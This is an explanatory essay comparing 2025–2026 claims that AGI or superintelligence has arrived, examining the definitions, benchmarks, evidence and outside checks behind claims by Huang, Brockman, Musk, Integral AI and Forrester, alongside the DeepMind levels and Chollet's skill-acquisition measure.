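# Comparing rival claims to have built artificial general intelligence

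## What does it take to compare two claims of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities match or exceed those of humans across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about how many tasks it must cover, which humans it must match, and how closely. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of fully automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived it around 2002. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that for years the term was associated with a small group whom many colleagues considered cranks. Business leaders then adopted it, and since late 2025 several of them have said, or come close to saying, that AGI exists.

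Narrow AI does one kind of thing, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is a system much more capable than humans across the board. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, points out that breadth and level of ability vary separately, so narrow, general and super don't form a single scale. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the ancestors of today's chatbots) were barely articulate, yet a user could set them almost any task in words. Agüera y Arcas counts those early models as AGI already. Someone who takes "general" to mean "superhuman" will find that absurd, even though the two of them may agree about everything the models did.

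This would matter less if AI had improved evenly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, notes that a machine that progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate might have met every definition of AGI at roughly the same time. Real systems have jagged profiles, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. A system may therefore satisfy one definition years before any system satisfies another, so some serious people can announce AGI while others think it is a decade away.

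### How people test an AI system

A test involves a model, the program that turns an input into an output, and a harness, the software that controls the model's input, memory and access to tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, states that anyone who tests an agent (a model that acts over many steps) tests the model and the harness together.

A task is a single problem with a stated condition for success. Each attempt is a trial, and a grader (code, another model or a person) decides whether it succeeded. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule matters because models behave differently from one run to the next. By Anthropic's calculation, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Either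 number could be reported as its score. Graders can also be wrong about what counts as success. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the task under the rules as written.

If the developers had the tasks in advance, the system may have trained on them, and a high score may show little more than memorization. Testers therefore prefer held-out tasks, which they keep from developers. A score of 80% is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

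All of this is visible in one real test, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize publishes a series of benchmarks for AI, and GPT-6 Astra is a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The tasks are turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal as well as the moves. The headline scores come from a "Semi-Private" set of games, separate from the public ones. For the human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and took for each level the median number of actions among those who finished it. (Among those who finished it: people who gave up do not enter the median.)

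Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Scores also depended heavily on reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation a model may use to think before it acts or answers. On the low setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the first harness. Published scores for the same model on the same set of games therefore range from 17.5% to 99.9%.

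The top score is so close to the maximum that the benchmark is saturated, at least in that harness, meaning it no longer separates the best systems. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI by skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill, rather than how well it performs skills it already has. The definition requires this efficiency for any skill a human can acquire, and games with fixed rules and closed goals are a small sample of those skills. A score can be accurate even when the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the quality people say it measures, is in doubt.

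### The five parts of a complete claim

A claimant is whoever says that a system is AGI, whether or not they built it. Anthropic's engineers think that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. To do that with a claim of AGI, the experts would need to know which system the claimant means, how AGI is defined, what the test is, what the evidence is, and who checked it. Claimants often leave most of this out. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both spoke of AGI as having arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

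They did at least point to a system, but "Astra" alone is too loose, because a system is a particular version in a particular harness at a particular effort setting. By early December 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He judged it more intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, so a finding about GPT-6 Astra does not automatically apply to it. It is also easy to credit one system with the work of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. As the AGI Society remarks, Astra may not be able to do everything that several systems can do together.

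The definition has to specify which humans a system must match, at which tasks, and under which conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats these as hidden parameters that largely determine the verdict. The group of people a system must match is called the reference class, and median adults, educated adults and professionals set quite different standards. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but a claimant can still supply a reference point by naming the people and the tasks. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), people usually argue about whether AGI exists while using different definitions,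 without noting the difference.

A definition of AGI does not determine how to test for it, and the AGI Society's review of many proposals concludes that no test is generally accepted. A test can measure something quite different from what the definition describes. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that Astra's leading scores at launch were for mathematics, software exploits and puzzles, and that OpenAI published no result on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The same article concedes that GDPval grades one-off tasks rather than jobs held over months, so a high score there would not have shown that Astra met the charter's definition either.

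Evidence is the result of running the test. A claim can have a clear definition and a fairly obvious test but no evidence. In March 2026, Huang equated AGI with the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, asked the technology analyst Gil Luria whether Astra could do that. Luria said it could in theory, but "it's a hypothetical" until someone sees such a company, built by one person with a model or by an agent alone.

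It also matters who checked each claim. ARC Prize ran its own test of Astra, but many of the other figures come from OpenAI. Aguilera Briones notes that an interest in the verdict does not make a claim false. It does make the claimant a poor choice of certifier. A certifier is a body with recognised authority to say that a system has met a stated threshold, and none exists yet for AGI.

### Two claims that never meet

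Suppose that a software company and a robotics laboratory each announce, in the same week, that they have built the first AGI. Both have been unusually thorough.

| Part of the claim | The company | The laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | A language model with a web browser and office software | A robot controller that starts with very little training |
| Definition | Does most paid office work as well as the median employee | Learns any new skill with as little practice as an adult needs |
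| Test | 300 tasks from customers' files | 40 unfamiliar machines to operate without instructions |
| Evidence | Acceptable work on 91% of the tasks | No more attempts than the median volunteer on 37 machines |
| Checked by | The company's own staff | A university group that built the machines |

The two claims don't contradict each other, although newspapers will report a dispute. The company never said that its model could master an unfamiliar machine in ten minutes, and the laboratory never said that its robot could reconcile an invoice. Every cell in the table could be true at once, including both claims to be first, since each system is first by its own builder's definition. Testing both systems on the company's 300 tasks wouldn't help much. The robot would presumably fail nearly all of them, but that wouldn't refute the laboratory, which claimed nothing about office work. A real contradiction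 requires someone to deny what someone else asserts. For example, an outsider might rerun the 300 tasks under the same conditions and get 60%.

A similar dispute arose over superintelligence in November 2026. After an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* observes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in his post. The two men were judging AI by different abilities, mathematics and driving, and a person could accept the facts on both sides without knowing whether "superintelligence" was the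 right word.

### What hangs on being believed

Musser estimates that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, and Hanna and Bender (2025), two critics of the industry, complain in *The Myth of AGI* that it attracts public spending as well. It is harder to show that a declaration of AGI moves money by itself. In September 2026 Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, with a model trained on chips from his own company, Nvidia, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to say so. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a computing company whose fortunes depend heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed the rise to OpenAI having the best model again, so it may not have been a response to the declaration.

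Companies also seem to use the term AGI more sparingly in documents for regulators. Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that 437 of 515 large listed US companies cited AI in their annual reports of 2026, but only Meta used AGI-related language in them. Across all types of filing since January 2023, 29 companies have used such language, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025.

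Under an earlier contract, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI, so a finding that it had done so would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. According to press accounts relayed by Tech Trenches, the two companies had made the term workable by tying it to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, which is more a payout threshold than a description of any ability. They rewrote the deal on April 27, 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Brockman was then free to call AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes from this remark that AGI has become a marketing term.

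Governments can't be as relaxed about the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition also decides when people can say AGI has arrived, and that this moment can trigger or delay regulation, reorder public research priorities, and change how a state decides whether to build its own systems or buy them from abroad.

Scientific credit is also at stake. An NDTV opinion piece, *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, contrasts AGI with earlier breakthroughs that outsiders could verify, such as the Wright brothers' twelve-second flight at Kitty Hawk. Many people doubted the Wrights until they flew before large crowds in 1908, but if anything this supports the argument, because outsiders changed their minds after watching. Nobody has agreed on what outsiders should look for in the case of AGI, so an investor, a regulator or a prize committee faced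 with the company and the laboratory above would have two well-documented announcements and no way to rank them.

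## Who has claimed AGI, and what exactly did they say?

Real claims of AGI have been much less detailed than the two imaginary ones. Most are a few sentences from a podcast, a press briefing or a post on X, and a small change of wording can turn a tentative statement into a definite one.

People argued about such wording well before the recent claims. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that one could reasonably view OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, recalls that many critics accused the team of hyping the model for commercial reasons, and that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". The word "incomplete" made the claim hard to refute, because anything GPT-4 couldn't do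 could be counted as one of the missing parts.

### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2021 by two former Google employees, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company likens the model's design to the layers of the human neocortex and sets three criteria for AGI. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help. It must learn them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects. It must also use no more energy to learn a skill than a human would.

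Few claimants have offered criteria this explicit, and a laboratory could measure the energy criterion. An adult's body runs on roughly 100 watts, so a person who learns to drive in 20 hours uses about 2 kilowatt-hours. It is harder to decide what to count. Integral AI refers to the "total" energy used in learning, which presumably includes any training the model had before it started on the new skill. But the person also had years of growing up before the first driving lesson, and the company doesn't say whether to count those. It also doesn't specify how many skills a system must learn, or how well. A robot that taught itself to stack crates and fold towels, safely and with little energy, might therefore satisfy all three criteria even if it couldn't read.

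Integral AI's evidence is one sentence in its announcement saying that robots acquired new skills in real-world environments without human supervision. The company doesn't list the skills, the number of attempts or the failures, and it gives no energy figure, although energy is one of its own criteria. HostZealot's *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI*, a short news item, notes that all the information comes from the company's press release and that no objective evidence confirms it.

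The podcast host who interviewed Jad Tarifi, the company's chief executive, was more impressed. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, finds it believable that the company has reached AGI, "or at least the foundation of it". A foundation for AGI is very different from AGI itself, and seems closer to what Tarifi claims. By Danaylov's account, Tarifi argues that the model can scale toward AGI, which he would not need to argue if it were already AGI. Tarifi also describes the model as "still in its infancy". "AGI-capable" may therefore mean only that the model could become AGI, which would be a forecast about Integral AI's architecture that nobody can check yet.

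### Huang and the billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang's first claim, in March 2026, used a definition supplied by his interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion, and whether that might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but not forever, so the company would not need to keep its value.

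Later in the same interview, Huang put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. Kahn takes this as a sign that Huang knows AI still falls short of human abilities. Strictly speaking, Huang's two answers are compatible, because Nvidia is worth more than $4 trillion and he has run it for 33 years, whereas Fridman's company could collapse the week after reaching its valuation. But the answers show how little Huang was claiming when he used the term AGI.

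Fridman's definition is unusually concrete, but Kahn reports that few AI researchers accept it. Most definitions refer to a vast range of human cognitive skills, many of which a founder doesn't need. A valuation also depends on what investors will pay, so the same agent could pass in a boom and fail in a slump. Huang's claim had a definition and a test, but he named no system that had built such a company, so there was no evidence to check.

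### Brockman and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman spoke about AGI several times around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, with varying degrees of commitment. He told a press briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Stan (2026), who quotes the Independent in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. Stan dates the briefing to Wednesday, September 2, while other outlets date it to the launch on September 3. Brockman could say this without claiming that any particular system is AGI.

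Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, has a more cautious version, in which Brockman called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On that wording, he defended a feeling without claiming that AGI had been achieved. He then predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." That remark points to Astra, but only as a tentative guess about what people will later conclude.

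His plainest statement was an explicit claim of AGI, made in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* both attributed the "AGI era" to OpenAI rather than to Brockman, its president. That is understandable, since he was speaking at the company's launch event. But OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" without calling it AGI, and the company has not made a claim that could be tested against its published definition. Altman, its chief executive, was less enthusiastic than Brockman. In a podcast interview before Brockman's remarks, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", but he also called it an "irrelevant marketing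 term" and saw no significance in declaring it.

Despite his reluctance, Altman has high expectations for the technology. On December 1, at an Amazon conference, he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports. In some ways that is a grander claim than Brockman's, but it is about models OpenAI has not yet released.

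As evidence, Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, and he posted on X that ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, was now saturated. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His praise was limited to the benchmark, and in his own blog post he wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Live Science quotes his reminder that when ARC Prize launched the test six months earlier, it had already said that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI.

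Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is easy to test, although he didn't name an example. One such failure would disprove a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it would barely weaken a claim that it matches most of them, and Brockman never specified which he meant.

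Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave a different reason for doubting that Astra is AGI. In her view, no definition or measure is stable enough to support that judgment. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but taken strictly, it would also prevent her from concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

### "AGI has arrived"

On September 6 Huang posted his second claim on X. *'AGI Has Arrived'*, by Kanchwala, reproduces the post in full. Huang described the hardware behind Astra but didn't mention anything Astra can do. He said OpenAI had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, wrote "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, and announced that 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors (GPUs) would come online next.

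Even the hardware figure is unclear. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Kanchwala takes this to mean more than 100,000 systems, while Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, takes it to mean more than 100,000 GPUs. An NVLink72 system links 72 GPUs, so Kanchwala's reading implies 72 times as many GPUs as Revell's. On either reading, the amount of hardware used to train Astra is weak evidence of what it can do.

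The post is also hard to reconcile with his March interview. If "we've achieved AGI" was true then, AGI existed more than five months before OpenAI released Astra in September, and Astra was only a better example of it. If AGI arrived with Astra, he was wrong in March. He could resolve the inconsistency by saying he had changed his definition, but he would then have to give the new one.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus is right that the post gave no evidence or definitions.

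Analysts at Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, took a position between the two men. Their *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accepts Huang's conclusion, though they think his post sounded more like marketing than measurement. They also accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write a definition of AGI and then turned to a list of requirements from a bet. They think several of those requirements describe superintelligence.

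The analysts published their criteria in August 2025, so they can say they didn't write them to fit Astra. They define AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains, pick up new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own software tools. They expected it to arrive in stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. At the competent stage, a system must act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over days, and notice gaps in its knowledge, even if it can't reliably fill them.

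They rate Astra above the first stage on tool-building because it wrote software libraries that nobody had specified while playing unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. They put it barely over the threshold on learning. It improved during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended, and it needed a special harness to manage its memory. They call collaboration "the thin leg". Current models can clarify a goal through conversation, if unreliably, but they don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

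Forrester names a system, defines AGI and gives a written assessment, which is more than Brockman or Huang provided. But its first stage of AGI sets a low bar. Software that works in one domain under close supervision is close to what most people mean by narrow AI, and it doesn't fit well with "autonomously" and "across domains" in Forrester's general definition. Most of the analysts' evidence about learning and tool-building also comes from a single set of games. They write that the first stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, even though they had themselves predicted it for some time between 2026 and 2030. A reader could accept everything they observed about Astra and still reasonably describe it as a capable assistant that isn't AGI.

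### Musk, LeCun and the Riemann hypothesis

In November the argument moved on to superintelligence, a larger claim than AGI. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes Musk as writing on November 22, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological development. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk was answering a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis, and that he had credited the proof of the hypothesis to superintelligence the day before.

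If the proof is his evidence, it is better than any evidence the other claimants produced. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, published it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it.

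Checkers had to confirm both the theorem's statement and its proof, because a valid formal proof can still prove a slightly different theorem from the one named in its title. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools first confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Separate programs then validated the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

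By early December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". Mathematicians are still working through the proof, as well as a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

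None of this casts much doubt on the result, but it is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge used an internal version of the model. By his own account, he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics he hadn't mastered. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries neither could make alone. Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had wanted to solve this problem for years. We can't tell from the proof how far Claude would have got with an ordinary user, or with none.

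It also doesn't show what else the same system can do. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar point about the physical world in his reply to Musk, which NDTV (2026) prints in full. He compared self-driving cars with teenage learners and said that developers already have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He concluded, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence."

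One user objected that the teenager had 17 years of training before the first lesson, which raises the same accounting problem as Integral AI's energy criterion. Another pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and claimed that they drive better than humans. Neither reply fully defends Musk's claim. A car that drives very well in some places would still not meet LeCun's standard, which requires it to drive in all conditions. But LeCun's examples refute Musk only if superintelligence has to include physical skill, which Musk never said.

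Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave an argument on the same day, but for a weaker conclusion. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks what still keeps models from greatly surpassing humans in every field is "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His precedent is OpenAI's model o3, which in December 2024 began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American mathematics competition. Those problems demand more raw ability than most jobs do, yet models were still of limited use in those jobs because they lacked context and practical skill. Over the next two years, developers reduced those weaknesses, and the models became capable assistants in coding and cybersecurity. Wang expects similar progress in nearly every field of research to follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

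Wang wasn't advertising his own product, since the proof came from a competitor's model. But his argument depends on separating intelligence from know-how. Anyone who defines AGI or superintelligence by what a system can do will count know-how as part of the achievement, and by that definition Wang has conceded that it hasn't happened yet. His forecast also relies on one precedent, in fields where a computer can often check the answer.

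### Strong systems without a claim

Anthropic has been much quieter about Claude than Musk was. It declined to comment on the proof to the press. In August, after an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis had failed but produced a new result, Anthropic claimed only that models like Claude can be useful to mathematicians, by extending "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas" in sometimes surprising ways. Its silence about the proof doesn't necessarily indicate doubt, since Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the day before Alpöge published, and a newly listed company has legal reasons to be careful about what it announces.

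In March 2026, a group of Google DeepMind researchers that included Shane Legg proposed that an AGI should at least match median human performance in all ten cognitive faculties they list. Kahn reports their view that current models exceed most people in mathematics and factual recall but trail average people in learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. They wrote this before Astra's release, so it doesn't settle how later models compare. Still, it would be hard for Google DeepMind to announce AGI based on a mathematics score while its researchers hold this view.

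A developer's silence about AGI doesn't mean its system is weaker, as the results table in OpenAI's own launch post shows. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, and by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business tasks. Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's previous model scored 60.9 on that index, just below Astra.

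Live Science adds that Astra ranked significantly lower than that previous model on Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, the benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Brockman's "this model" was also behind a competitor's, Fable 5.1, on the broadest measure in his company's own table. That measure is a composite index, which has its own problems, and the result doesn't make Fable 5.1 the better system overall. But if Astra is AGI, Brockman would need either to call Fable 5.1 AGI too or to explain why the areas in which Astra leads are the ones that count. Forrester's analysts more or less do the first, applying their label to "Astra, or Claude Fable" in the right harness.

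### The claims side by side

In this table, a dash means that the claimant offered nothing under that heading.

| Claimant | System | Definition | Evidence | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integral AI, December 2025 | An "AGI-capable" model, tested in robots | Learns new skills alone, safely, and for no more energy than a human | Reports of robots learning unsupervised, without figures | None, according to HostZealot |
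| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | – | Can build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly (Fridman's definition) | – | Nothing to check |
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | Computer use and ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize confirmed its score and declined to call it AGI |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | Quantity of training hardware | None of any ability, since he cited none |
| Forrester, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, "or Claude Fable" | First of four stages: effective in one domain under close supervision | Mainly Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize for the score; Forrester's own analysts for the criteria |
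| Elon Musk, November 2026 (superintelligence) | Unnamed; Claude, from the context | – | The Riemann proof, from the context | Two Lean groups confirmed the proof |
| Alexandr Wang, November 2026 (superintelligence "arriving") | AI models in general | Greatly surpasses humans in every field | The Riemann proof and progress since 2024 | Two Lean groups confirmed the proof; the rest is a forecast |

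## Do the rival definitions describe the same achievement?

Few of the claimants defined AGI, and the definitions they used had little in common. Agreeing on a threshold would solve this if all definitions measured the same thing and differed only in how much of it they required. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) takes roughly this view and places several well-known definitions at different levels of one scale. Aguilera Briones compared that scale with two other proposals and concluded that they "are not three estimates of one quantity". If he is right, agreeing on a threshold won't be enough to reconcile the definitions.

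### OpenAI's charter

In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To show that a system meets this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work people pay for, compare the system with people at each, and find that it does better at most of them with little supervision. The charter has no such list or test and doesn't say who would judge the result.

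Almost every word of the charter's definition allows more than one reading. If desk work accounted for 60% of wages but only 40% of jobs, systems that did all of it better than people would meet the definition by wages but not by jobs. "Systems" is plural, so a large collection of specialised programs might qualify together. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues think the charter best matches their fourth level, which requires a system to reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults. On their reading, a program that drafts contracts better than 60% of lawyers would fall far short, although many people would say it outperforms humans.

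They also object that economic value seems to depend on deployment. A system might be able to diagnose patients better than doctors but create no economic value because the law forbids it to practise. The amount of valuable work also changes as AI improves. If software translated every document for almost nothing, translation would become a smaller share of what people pay for, and the software would get less credit for mastering it. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting that avoids both problems. It requires that AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

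OpenAI hasn't always used the charter's wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but didn't define AGI.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shane Legg, reviewed nine definitions before proposing their own. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The examples in this table are theirs and date from 2023.

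| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until a later revision) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
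| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Above the first level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system is Competent at writing English if it writes at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks. It doesn't have to be autonomous either, because the team grades autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to independent agent. Someone could build an Exceptional AGI and use it only as a tool. The charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of its definition.

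The team thinks that Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses AGI in this sense. It describes the models of the time as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so it predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

Nobody can apply the levels strictly yet, because the team didn't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. But they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule out AGI at a given level. These two statements don't fit together well. If Toby Walsh found his trivial thing that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, it would rule out AGI under the second statement but hardly count against Astra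 under the first.

A system's level also depends on who is using it. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also divide generality into five levels, the fourth of which requires an agent to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the DeepMind grid classes systems only as narrow or general. A system that handled 40% of cognitive tasks at a professional level would have no obvious place in that grid.

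### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

A developer can make a system good at almost any chosen task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data, but the system may still be helpless at a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up better at those tasks.

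His formal version uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a program S, written H(S), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and let T be the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples. The generalization difficulty of the task is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when T is available as a starting point. If S takes 100 bits to describe and 40 of those bits are still missing once T is known, the difficulty is 0.4. If the practice solution already works on the test, the difficulty is zero.

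One of his examples shows how the shortest summary of past experience can leave out information a system will need later. The practice data label the number −0.75 false and 0.15 true. The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both, but it fails on the test number, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores the practice data and copies the label of the nearest number gets it right.

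Chollet measures a system's prior knowledge in a similar way, as the share of the solution that the system supplies before it has practised:

P = (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S)

A system is intelligent to the extent that it gets good at difficult tasks from little prior knowledge and little experience. Practice counts as experience only to the extent that it gives the system relevant new information. If a solution requires 100 bits of information and the system lacks only 25 of them at the start, its prior knowledge (P) is 0.75, and most of the credit belongs to whoever built it. No general method can compute algorithmic complexity (H) exactly, so in practice researchers need benchmarks such as the ARC-AGI series.

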